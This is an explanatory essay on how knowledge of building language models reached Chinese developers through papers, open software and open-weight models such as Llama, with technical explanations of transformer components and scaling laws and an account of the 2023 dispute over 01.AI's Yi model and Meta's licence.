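# Open publication and open-weight models as the main channel of AI knowledge to China

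## What it takes to build a language model and how that knowledge travels

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. American companies built the models that first drew the public's attention, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now make strong models of their own. Much of what Chinese developers needed to know was public. They could read research papers, copy open-source code, and download finished models that Meta and other companies had put online.

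Governments and AI companies also worry about theft by hackers, spies or employees. How much theft could add to this free material depends on what a developer needs and which of those things are openly available.

### The ingredients

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, lists three inputs to modern AI: computing power, data and algorithms. "Algorithms" here ranges from the design of the network to things that only its engineers know, so it helps to divide the category.

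The architecture is the design of the neural network, meaning which computations happen in which order. Nearly every large language model uses some version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and few developers start from scratch. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how one small model was built by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, reports that Alibaba's first Qwen models started from the architecture of Meta's Llama. It also reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. Developers reuse proven designs because other people have already found and fixed the problems in them.

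Training code is the software that trains the model. The hard part of writing it is keeping hundreds or thousands of chips busy on a single job. The core of Megatron-LM, an open framework from Nvidia that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, has about 93,000 lines of code.

Language models are trained on trillions of tokens of text. (A token is a word or a piece of one; four tokens make about three English words.) Hugging Face says that choosing and cleaning this data influences the result by far the most, apart from how often a team gets to train. It is hard to tell by intuition which data will help. For example, adding scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like excellent material.

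The recipe is a team's decisions about how to use the rest: the settings, the order of the stages, the mix of data in each, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), on 8 trillion tokens of general web text, code and mathematics, then 2 trillion with better code and mathematics mixed in, then 1.1 trillion that included worked reasoning. It then gave the model extra training on longer and longer passages. In the first attempt, the model began to score worse on tests than it should have after 1 trillion tokens, although the usual measure of training error looked fine. A bug in the code that splits the model across chips had given half the weights bad starting values, so the team restarted from the beginning. It noticed the problem partly because it had kept intermediate copies of an older model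 to compare against. Hugging Face complains that published papers mostly show what worked.

Developing a language model takes far more computing power than the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6%. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, machine-written training data and models that were never released. Much of the spending therefore goes to finding out what works, and a company that already knew could in principle avoid much of it. The evidence that followers do so is weak. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai, also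 a follower, spends about the same proportion on exploration as OpenAI.

A model design is of limited use without enough chips to train the model. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. In April 2021, less than a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, Huawei and its partners released PanGu-α with 207 billion. But Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, when it had used only about a fifth of GPT-3's training computation.

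Building a language model also takes experienced engineers. Hugging Face believes that engineers learn training by doing it, and that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Two or three people with enough chips could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3 (pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, on the largest body of text). Some of what these people know can't be fully written down, and this is called tacit knowledge.

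### What weights are

A language model splits text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a score for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in those layers.

A model's weights start out random. In training, the program predicts the next token of a real text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, one of the settings in the training recipe. After enough steps, the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Seven billion weights at two bytes each make a 14-gigabyte file, which fits on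 an ordinary laptop. Developers store the weights in named blocks called tensors.

Someone who reads a paper still has to implement the method it describes. Published code saves some of that work, but whoever downloads it must supply the data and chips to train a model. Weights are the trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists only two things needed to use them: the architecture, which the file may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

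In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, identified three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Other people can adapt the model to purposes its developer never planned, for far less than the cost of training a new one. They can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. And the developer cannot take it back, since anyone with a copy can pass it on.

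Model weights mostly do not show how to make the next model. A weight file gives its holder a working model at once, while a training method can improve every model the holder builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw this contrast for stolen material, but it applies equally to downloads. The file reveals some of the methods used to make it, but it contains neither the training data nor the failed runs.

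Developers could publish those as well, but very few do. In May 2026 the G7 governments set out a scale of openness whose top tier requires the weights, the code to run the model, the training code and the full training data. RedMonk, a software-industry analyst firm, looked at 40 models that were open to some degree and found none that reached even the second tier. The closest were published without some or all of their training code. The Allen Institute for AI is a rare exception. With *Olmo 3* (2025), it released the exact data mixes, 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining, and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Most "open" models are therefore open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run but could not rebuild.

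### The routes

Knowledge of how to build a model can cross a border in papers, in open code and datasets, or in released weights. It can leak out through a paid service, when a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's (distillation). It moves with people who change jobs. And someone can steal it. A rough grading of what each route carries looks like this:

| | Papers | Open code and datasets | Released weights | Outputs of a paid service | People who move | Covert theft |
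|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hints | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | Description only | Yes | No | No | From memory | Yes |
| Data | Description only | Some | No | Yes, machine-written | Little | Yes |
| Recipe | In part | In part | Traces | Traces | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power | No | No | Saves some | Saves some | No | Saves some |
| Experience | Little | Little | No | No | Yes | Little |

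None of these routes supplies computing power, which companies get by buying chips, renting them through the cloud or smuggling them. But weights can partly replace computing power, because the recipient gets a model that someone else has already trained.

Theft can add the most when it targets the recipe, since the open routes carry only part of it. The recipe is also hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that it exists as code, as internal documents and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so a thief can steal the files or get someone to talk. But a stolen recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

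Knowledge can also spread with almost no technical detail, because a developer that learns something is possible can direct its effort there and work out the method alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Several other laboratories had reasoning models of their own within months, although OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked.

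### Two claims that people run together

Even if most of what Chinese laboratories learned from abroad came through open channels, theft could still add significantly to it. People discussing China and AI often overlook this and conclude that theft has little effect because open channels supplied the larger share of the knowledge.

The claim about shares has decent support. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Llama and its architecture, before the country's best models moved beyond it. But "most" is a judgement, because knowledge can't be counted. The record is also lopsided, because citations and downloads are counted, while a successful theft may leave no public trace.

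How much a developer gains from theft depends on how long it would need to work out the stolen techniques itself, even if it learned nearly everything else from open sources. Suppose a developer needs a hundred techniques to match a rival and finds ninety-five of them in papers and code. If it would need only a few weeks to work out the other five, stealing them gains it almost nothing. If it would need two years, and nothing else holds the developer up, stealing them saves it two years.

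The useful test of a theft is how much later the capability would have arrived without it. Let *T*<sub>with</sub> be the date on which a developer reaches some capability with the stolen material, and *T*<sub>without</sub> the date on which it would otherwise have reached it, with its own research continuing and every legal channel still open. The theft brought the capability forward by *T*<sub>without</sub> − *T*<sub>with</sub>, and it was redundant if that difference is close to zero. NTIA uses a similar comparison for the risks of open weights, counting only the risk they add to what closed models and other technology already pose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a related idea, the "shelf life" of a secret, which depends partly on how long someone else takes to discover the same thing.

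The answer depends on the secret, the thief and the timing. A better training recipe does a great deal for a laboratory that has the chips but is stuck, and nothing for one that could not afford to run it. One example from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Stealing it well before its inventors published it would have let the thief improve every model it trained from then on, while stealing it a week before publication would have gained only a week. The test does not count savings alone, so a theft that spares a company a fortune in experiments without changing its model's release date counts as redundant unless the savings speed up something else.

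Nobody observes *T*<sub>without</sub>, but cases where outsiders rebuilt a closed system give some idea of its size. Besides the reasoning models, Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. The overall lag is another clue, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. But the observed lag already includes the effect of any theft that took place, so the wait without theft could have been longer than the lag suggests.

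### Chronology

- **2017:** Google researchers publish the transformer architecture.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI announces GPT-3. It does not offer access to the model in China.
- **April 2021:** Huawei and its partners release PanGu-α.
- **August 2022:** Tsinghua University and partners release GLM-130B, an open model in Chinese and English.
- **October 2022:** The US government restricts exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models.
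- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- **24 February 2023:** Meta releases Llama, with its weights and the code to run it, according to an explainer from the broadcaster PBS. By 8 March the weights have leaked online.
- **November 2023:** The Chinese start-up 01.AI releases Yi, and a dispute follows over how much the model owes to Llama.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1.
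- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with a paper on its methods.
- **Late July 2025:** Chinese open-weight language models overtake American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face since late 2023, by the count of Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*.
- **March 2026:** The Chinese total reaches 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for American models.
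- **August 2026:** Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO*.

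## What research papers and open code gave Chinese developers

Chinese laboratories had been training large language models for more than two years when Meta released Llama in February 2023. The earliest model that Ding and Xiao studied, CPM, dates from December 2020. Tsinghua University and the state-sponsored Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) trained it on 64 Nvidia chips in two weeks. By July 2021 the search company Baidu had ERNIE 3.0, whose English version set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard test of English comprehension.

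OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, but anyone there could read the paper about it, and some teams measured themselves against its figures. Inspur, a maker of servers, released Yuan 1.0 in October 2021 with 245 billion weights. Its researchers set their training computation directly beside GPT-3's, at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days to 3,650. (One petaFLOP/s-day is what hardware doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second gets through in a day.)

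Chinese developers had more trouble getting chips than ideas. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model on 128 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 120 days but cut the run to 35 days. Only three of the 26 projects explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips.

Chinese developers had already used published papers to build models of GPT-3's size, though reported sizes could be misleading. English-language coverage presented BAAI's WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion weights, as the largest language model ever trained. Ding and Xiao found that the name referred to a series of separate models, and that no paper clearly described one with 1.75 trillion weights.

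### Where the parts of Llama came from

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta published with its Llama model, covered the architecture in a few short paragraphs. It listed three changes to the 2017 transformer and named the earlier model behind each one: GPT-3, Google's PaLM and GPT-Neo. In July 2023, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) added a fourth change to the list, none of which Meta had invented.

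A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it ten words later. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Each part adds its result to the list of numbers that represents the token.

Those numbers can grow or shrink out of control over dozens of layers, so designers rescale them, a step called normalisation. The original design rescales after each part. If *x* is the token's list and *F* is the attention or feed-forward block, *x* becomes Norm(*x* + *F*(*x*)). Llama uses pre-normalisation, which rescales only what goes into the block, so *x* becomes *x* + *F*(Norm(*x*)). The list then passes from layer to layer without being rescaled, and training is less likely to break down. Llama also uses RMSNorm, a kind of rescaling that takes little computation,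 from a 2019 paper by Zhang and Sennrich. It divides every number by the root mean square of the list, √((*x*<sub>1</sub>² + … + *x*<sub>d</sub>²)/*d*), and multiplies by a learned factor.

In a 2024 article, EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and publishes open language models, traced where these parts came from. Several groups proposed pre-normalisation, including Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 transformer paper, had used it too, but described it inconsistently. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), developers who use it accept somewhat worse performance in return for stability, but GLM, the Tsinghua design, was unstable with it above 100 billion weights.

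The second change is to the feed-forward block. In the 2017 design, this block multiplies the token's list by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by another matrix. Noam Shazeer of Google tried out several replacements in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The one that Llama uses, SwiGLU, is

FFN(*x*) = (Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*) *W*<sub>2</sub>, with Swish(*z*) = *z*/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>),

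where *W*, *V* and *W*<sub>2</sub> are matrices of weights and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. One branch therefore controls how much of the other gets through. Three matrices take up more room than two, so Meta reduced the block's inner width from 4*d* to 8*d*/3, which brings the number of weights back to where it was.

Nobody has a good explanation of why SwiGLU helps. Shazeer attributed it to "divine benevolence", and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theory as poorly understood. This hardly matters to a laboratory trying to catch up, because it can copy the one-line formula and get the same benefit without knowing why it works.

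Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) came from researchers at Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, in 2021. Attention compares a "query" computed from one token with a "key" computed from another, and on its own this comparison takes no account of word order. RoPE turns each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which the query *q* and the key *k* hold two numbers each and can be written as complex numbers. The score between tokens at positions *m* and *n* is then

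Re[ *q* *k̄* e<sup>i(*m*−*n*)θ</sup> ],

where *k̄* is the complex conjugate of *k* and θ is a fixed angle. The positions enter only through *m* − *n*, so the tokens at positions 5 and 3 affect each other exactly as they would at positions 1,005 and 1,003. For longer lists, the model splits the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed.

EleutherAI helped to popularise RoPE among Western researchers, and Meta's paper credits GPT-Neo, an EleutherAI model, for the idea. So a Chinese company's method went into an American model that Chinese companies then copied. Chinese engineers are still improving RoPE. In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), Chen, Yue and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, rewrote the rotation as matrix operations that give the same result faster on NPUs, the kind of AI chip that Huawei makes.

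The change in Llama 2 was grouped-query attention, which Google researchers published in 2023. It saves memory when a model is in use. A model writes one token at a time. For every earlier token, it stores a key, which it compares with the current token, and a "value" (the information to pass on), so it doesn't have to compute them again. Each layer has many heads that make these comparisons in parallel, and in ordinary attention every head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one set.

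Yi-34B, the larger of 01.AI's models, uses grouped-query attention to save memory. According to the company's technical report, *Yi* (2024), the model has 60 layers, each with 56 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, the keys and values for each token take up 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte. A passage of 4,096 tokens needs 1 gigabyte, compared with 7 for ordinary attention. Meta used the method only in its larger Llama 2 models, but 01.AI also used it in its model with 6 billion weights and saw no loss of quality.

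EleutherAI concluded from this history that Llama 2 gave 01.AI no innovation that it could not already get, which is right about the individual components but I think undervalues Meta's choice of which ones to combine. Narang and colleagues tested many proposed improvements to the transformer in one shared implementation in 2021, and most did not help. Meta had paid to show that one particular combination trains well at 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and a follower could copy it without knowing which components mattered.

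Nobody has measured how much work this saved. It may have saved 01.AI little, since the company reports that it ran extensive architecture experiments anyway and ended up with a standard design.

### What a scaling law gives and withholds

Papers also helped developers decide how big to make a model. A scaling law predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 DeepMind published one, with a model called Chinchilla, of the form

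*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>,

where *L* is the error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. DeepMind estimated the other constants from a large number of training runs. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model reads. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as many operations. A developer with a fixed computing budget can therefore calculate the best split between a larger model and more text. DeepMind estimated this at roughly 20 tokens per weight, or 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights.

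DeepMind's paper changed what Chinese laboratories built. Ding and Xiao report that the race for ever larger models abated after it appeared. Huawei's PanGu-α, which ran short of computing power, had been trained on about one token for every five weights, a hundredth of the ratio DeepMind recommended. Because DeepMind published its results, other laboratories could avoid building models too big for their training data without running the experiments themselves.

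The law does not pay for the training run, though. Yi-34B has 34 billion weights, and 01.AI trained it on 3.1 trillion tokens:

6 × (34 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

That is about twice what GPT-3's training took. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and a large training run gets perhaps 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At that rate, the run needs about 5.1 billion chip-seconds, or 1.4 million chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, the number Meta used for its largest first-generation Llama, it would last about 29 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $2.8 million.

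Meta's figures suggest this estimate is about right. Touvron and colleagues reported 1,038,336 A100-hours for training a Llama 2 model with 34 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens, which scales to 1.6 million hours for Yi's 3.1 trillion tokens. Training for the first Llama was more efficient, running at about 48% of the chips' maximum speed, and at that rate Yi would have needed 1.2 million hours. None of these figures includes 01.AI's experiments or failed runs. The US government restricted exports of the A100 and other chips to China in October 2022.

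For the same computation, DeepMind's rule would have recommended about 73 billion weights and 1.5 trillion tokens, almost exactly the figures for Chinchilla itself. 01.AI chose a model half that size and trained it on twice as much text, because it wanted a model that people could run on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte each, 34 billion weights take up 17 gigabytes. The reasoning for training a smaller model on more text was public too. The first Llama paper had argued that DeepMind's rule minimises the computation used in training and ignores the computation needed to run the model afterwards. It also reported that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens.

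DeepMind's published scaling law has no term for the quality of the text and doesn't cover how to filter it. DeepMind fitted the law's constants to its own data, so a developer with different data has to run small experiments to check how far they still hold. 01.AI attributes Yi's performance mainly to its data, and says it preferred 3 trillion carefully filtered tokens to 10 trillion with little filtering.

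### Open software

A laboratory also has to turn the equations into a program that runs on thousands of chips, and Chinese developers could download much of that program.

Meta's researchers first released PyTorch, the software on which most of the other tools run. An engineer writes the computation that turns tokens into predictions, and PyTorch calculates how the error depends on every weight. Without something like it, the team would have to derive and program that calculation by hand and redo it after each change to the design.

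Training a large model also takes more memory than one chip has. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, which cover the weight itself, its latest correction, and a record of earlier corrections. For Yi-34B that comes to 544 gigabytes, while the larger version of the A100 holds 80. *Yi* names two tools that reduce the memory each chip needs, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Megatron splits the model across chips by dividing its matrices and by putting different layers on different chips. DeepSpeed helps when developers speed up training by running many copies of the model on different text at the same time. Each copy would normally keep its own full record of past corrections, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes. A DeepSpeed method called ZeRO-1 divides a single record among the copies.

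FlashAttention, from a group at Stanford University, speeds up attention. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each attention head computes a table of almost 17 million scores, one for each pair of tokens. FlashAttention computes the table in small pieces and never stores all of it, which saves memory and avoids much slow copying. 01.AI and Alibaba both used it.

PagedAttention, from researchers at Berkeley, is a method for running a finished model. A company that serves many users has to store keys and values for every conversation without knowing how long each will be. PagedAttention allocates memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, so one chip can serve more people.

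Hugging Face's transformers library contains ready-made code for running and fine-tuning almost every well-known open model. A new laboratory can load a competitor's model with a few lines of code and test it. If the laboratory releases its own model in the same format and with the same tensor names, other people's tools will work with it. The dispute over Yi began with a request to rename two of its tensors for this reason.

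Chinese developers also used open tools for some of their data preparation. 01.AI began with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It used CCNet, a published pipeline, to identify languages and score the text, then removed duplicates with a procedure from a 2023 paper. But it had to add its own filters, partly because the Chinese pages in Common Crawl contain a particularly high share of pornography and gambling.

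01.AI says it built its training infrastructure by improving open tools and adding software they lacked. This software moved jobs between clouds as chips became free, spotted faulty machines, and restarted runs after crashes. Failures are frequent because training can take months on thousands of chips. 01.AI's account is more modest and more believable than EleutherAI's claim that the company had to build the infrastructure from scratch.

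I know of no estimate of how many engineer-years the free software saved. Some Chinese companies wrote their own alternatives because they worried about depending on foreign frameworks and chips. Baidu has PaddlePaddle, and Huawei trained PanGu-α with its own MindSpore framework on its own processors. When OpenAI kept GPT-3 out of China, one BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". Open software is much harder to withhold than a paid service, since anyone who has a copy can keep using it. But Megatron is Nvidia's software for Nvidia's chips, and a company that has to use other hardware must rewrite or replace some of the free software.

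### What Alibaba took from Llama

In Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Bai, Bai and colleagues wrote that they had "adopted the recent open-source approach of training large language models, LLaMA". They described Llama as widely regarded as the best open model and listed what they had changed.

| | Llama 2 | Qwen (2023) | Yi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the report | 70 billion weights | 14 billion | 34 billion |
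| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | Up to 3 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| Vocabulary | 32,000 tokens | About 152,000 | 64,000 |
| Word order | RoPE | RoPE | RoPE, adjusted for long texts |
| Feed-forward block | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU |
| Grouped-query attention | Larger models only | No | All models |

The biggest visible difference is the vocabulary, the list of tokens that a model can read and write. If a vocabulary contains few Chinese words, Chinese text breaks into many small pieces and takes more computation to process. Alibaba started with cl100k, a vocabulary in OpenAI's open-source text-splitting tool tiktoken, and added common Chinese characters and words. Alibaba could therefore build on the way GPT-4 split up text, even though OpenAI had not published the model's weights or architecture.

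Bai and colleagues also describe smaller decisions about the architecture. A model can use the same table of weights to read tokens in and to score the next one. After preliminary experiments, Alibaba chose separate tables, which take more memory, to get better performance. It also added constants, called biases, to the computation of queries, keys and values to help the model handle texts longer than those in training. It credits that idea to Su, the lead author of the RoPE paper, and cites a writer using the name "bloc97" for another method of handling long texts. Useful knowledge also spread through informal posts, which a count of journal and conference papers would miss.

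Alibaba's researchers collected their own training text instead of getting it from Llama. They gathered up to 3 trillion tokens in several languages, mostly Chinese and English, scored the text with several models and checked samples by hand. Meta had described the text behind Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources. It had disclosed more about the first Llama, whose paper lists seven sources with their shares, including 67% from Common Crawl and 4.5% from Wikipedia. EleutherAI argues that data is the main difference between language models and that Meta disclosed nothing useful about it with Llama 2.

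### Counting what developers reused

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the most detailed count of reused code. It covers the model designs in Hugging Face's transformers library as of 13 November 2026 and examines three blocks of code in each: attention, feed-forward, and the layer that joins them. It found 288 blocks that one design takes from another. Llama supplied by far the most, with 80 blocks used in 47 designs. DeepSeek-V3 came next with 13, and a Qwen3 model supplied 12.

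Two of the 15 designs added to Hugging Face's library in 2023 took at least two of their three blocks from another model, compared with 39 of 48 in 2025. Some of the rise comes from a change in how the library's programmers work, because around 2024 Hugging Face began to write new models as edits of old ones. Türkoğlu could not separate this effect from real changes in model design.

He also compared the code of individual models with Llama's line by line. The attention code of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional feature that is off by default. The added lines normalise the queries and keys, which keeps training stable. In its report, Alibaba credits the method to a 2023 paper.

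Türkoğlu made the same comparison for Google's Gemma, France's Mistral and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and they also differ from Llama by only a few changes. Developers in several countries have settled on nearly the same architecture, which Google researchers largely invented, so those four lines don't prove dependence on Meta or show who influenced whom. A small change in code can also make a large difference in training.

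The magazine WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found over 100 papers by researchers at Chinese institutions in which Llama played a central part, and over 60 by American authors that used Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that the conference accepted 5,290 papers, so the Chinese papers that relied on Llama made up about 2% of the total. They made up a larger share of the Chinese papers, since many of the 5,290 came from elsewhere. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States in papers presented that year.

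The count is weak evidence about how Chinese companies learned to build models. Academics often use Llama because it is convenient for testing an idea, which a paper can do without training a new model. The count also misses knowledge that has become routine. Someone who works with Qwen benefits from SwiGLU and grouped-query attention without mentioning Google or Meta. By 2025, Chinese researchers also had strong models from their own country to work with, so a count from 2023 would have been better evidence.

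Papers often left out details of how models were trained. Türkoğlu took a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models from around the world and had AI models check what each disclosed. Twenty-nine gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the amount of computation used, and two described the mix of training text well enough for someone else to rebuild it. Only one report did all three. The AI models often disagreed about whether a report described the text mix well enough, and no human has checked their work.

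## The 2023 dispute over 01.AI's Yi and Meta's Llama

The best-documented dispute over a Chinese developer's use of Llama began with a request to rename parts of a file. Kai-Fu Lee, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, started 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. On 2 November the company put its first two models, Yi-6B and Yi-34B, on Hugging Face. Four days later Bloomberg reported that 01.AI was worth more than $1 billion. PYMNTS quoted Lee as telling Bloomberg that Llama 2 had been "the gold standard" and that he wanted to provide "a superior alternative".

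### Two renamed tensors

Within days Eric Hartford, a researcher at the conversational-AI company Convai, wrote to 01.AI on Hugging Face under the username ehartford. He thanked the company for an excellent model, said it used "exactly Llama's architecture except for two tensors renamed", and asked 01.AI to use Llama's tensor names.

In the version of Llama that Hugging Face's software loads, each layer has four tensors for attention, three for the feed-forward block and two for normalisation. Yi's layers had the same nine, but 01.AI had renamed only the two for normalisation, from `input_layernorm` to `ln1` and from `post_attention_layernorm` to `ln2`. These two tensors hold the learned factors that RMSNorm multiplies by. Yi-34B has 60 layers and each of these tensors holds 7,168 numbers, so the renamed tensors contain 860,160 numbers in total, or about one in 40,000 of the model's weights.

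A tensor's name doesn't affect what the model computes. But programs find tensors by name, so software for Llama would fail on Yi until someone adapted it. Hartford expected people to publish copies with Llama's tensor names anyway, and thought 01.AI would do better to make the change itself before the model became popular. chargoddard published such a copy, *Yi-34B-Llama*, which loads with the standard Llama code.

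Richard Lin, 01.AI's open-source director, replied on 14 November, agreeing to restore Llama's names and calling the change "an oversight". He wrote that the engineers had renamed several things in the code during training experiments and had forgotten to change them back before the release. A day later, 01.AI gave a slightly different reason in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. It said it had changed the names to "fully test" Llama and had not meant to hide where the model came from.

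Neither explanation makes clear why an experiment would need new names. But the change would have been a poor disguise, because seven of the nine names in every layer still matched Llama's and anyone could open the file.

The repair showed that Yi and Llama had essentially the same architecture. For Yi-6B, cArlIcon's update, *compatible with Llama*, changed 64 entries in the model's index, two for each of its 32 layers. It also deleted 01.AI's own 1,028-line program for running the model and set Hugging Face's software to load Yi as a Llama. If the architectures had differed significantly, Yi would then have failed to load or produced nonsense.

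### The press and EleutherAI's reply

A participant in Hartford's thread wrote that 01.AI had "faced widespread criticism in the Chinese media this week", and that many people thought it had renamed the tensors to get round Llama 2's licence. According to TechNode, 01.AI told Chinese outlets that Yi drew on the industry's best public results and that its design was based on GPT's proven structure. Almost any developer could have said the same, and TechNode's account of the answer does not mention Llama. An AI entrepreneur from Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that developers should show more respect for open-source conventions, and compared giving credit to citing a research paper.

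The story reached a much larger audience on 21 February 2024, when the New York Times published an article on China's dependence on American AI that used 01.AI as an example. The newspaper reported that some of the start-up's technology had come from Llama, and that 01.AI had then "built on Meta's technology" by training its system with new data. Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Meta's trained model and trained it further, which would make Yi a derivative model, but nothing in Hartford's thread showed that 01.AI had done so.

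In its rebuttal, EleutherAI said the article's mistake came from misreading the thread. Hartford had raised a compatibility problem similar to ones EleutherAI had run into with many of its own early models. EleutherAI added that Meta had invented none of the changes in Llama 2 and that 01.AI had assembled its own training data. It concluded that Yi was no more "built on" Llama 2 than on unreleased models such as Google's PaLM.

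That comparison goes too far, because 01.AI could only read about PaLM but could copy code from Llama. Its technical report, *Yi*, states that the model's code is "based on LLaMA's" implementation. The report came out in early March 2024, before EleutherAI's article, which discusses it but does not mention this statement. The New York Times was therefore right that some of Yi's technology came from Llama, and EleutherAI was right that this did not make Yi a retrained Llama.

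Much of the confusion came from treating three separate questions as one: whether 01.AI gave Meta proper credit, whether it broke Meta's licence, and how much it learned from Llama.

### The licence

Chinese developers had reason to take Meta's terms seriously. In July 2023, 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2023), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, warned in *生成式人工智能* ("Generative AI") that not everyone was free to use the first Llama and that breaching its terms carried several kinds of risk. Llama 2 came out on easier terms shortly afterwards.

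Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, change and redistribute the model for free. Anyone who passes on Llama 2 or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement. Nobody may use Llama 2 or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except for derivatives of Llama 2. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and Fortune (2023) explained that the count was for June 2023, the month before the release. The limit applied to Tencent, whose WeChat had over a billion users. 01.AI was far below the limit and could grow past it later without needing Meta's permission.

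The licence covers code as well as weights. It defines Llama 2 to include model code and the code for running, training and fine-tuning the model, if Meta distributes that code on its own download page.

JosephusCheung, a commenter in Hartford's thread, based an argument on this definition. If 01.AI adopted Llama's format, people would run Yi with Llama's code. Llama's licence covers that code and bans its use to improve other models, so 01.AI would either be in breach or have to declare Yi a derivative of Llama and accept Meta's terms. He also wanted 01.AI to give up some rights. Yi's licence reserved ownership of the models to 01.AI, whereas Llama 2's lets people own the modifications they make.

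Hartford answered that the licence applied to the trained weights and that nobody could copyright a neural network's architecture. He compared the case to the many programs that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service without falling under OpenAI's terms. An engineer from Hugging Face then wrote that the Llama code in its transformers library "IS NOT subject to the Llama licence", and that Hugging Face had made sure of this when it added the model.

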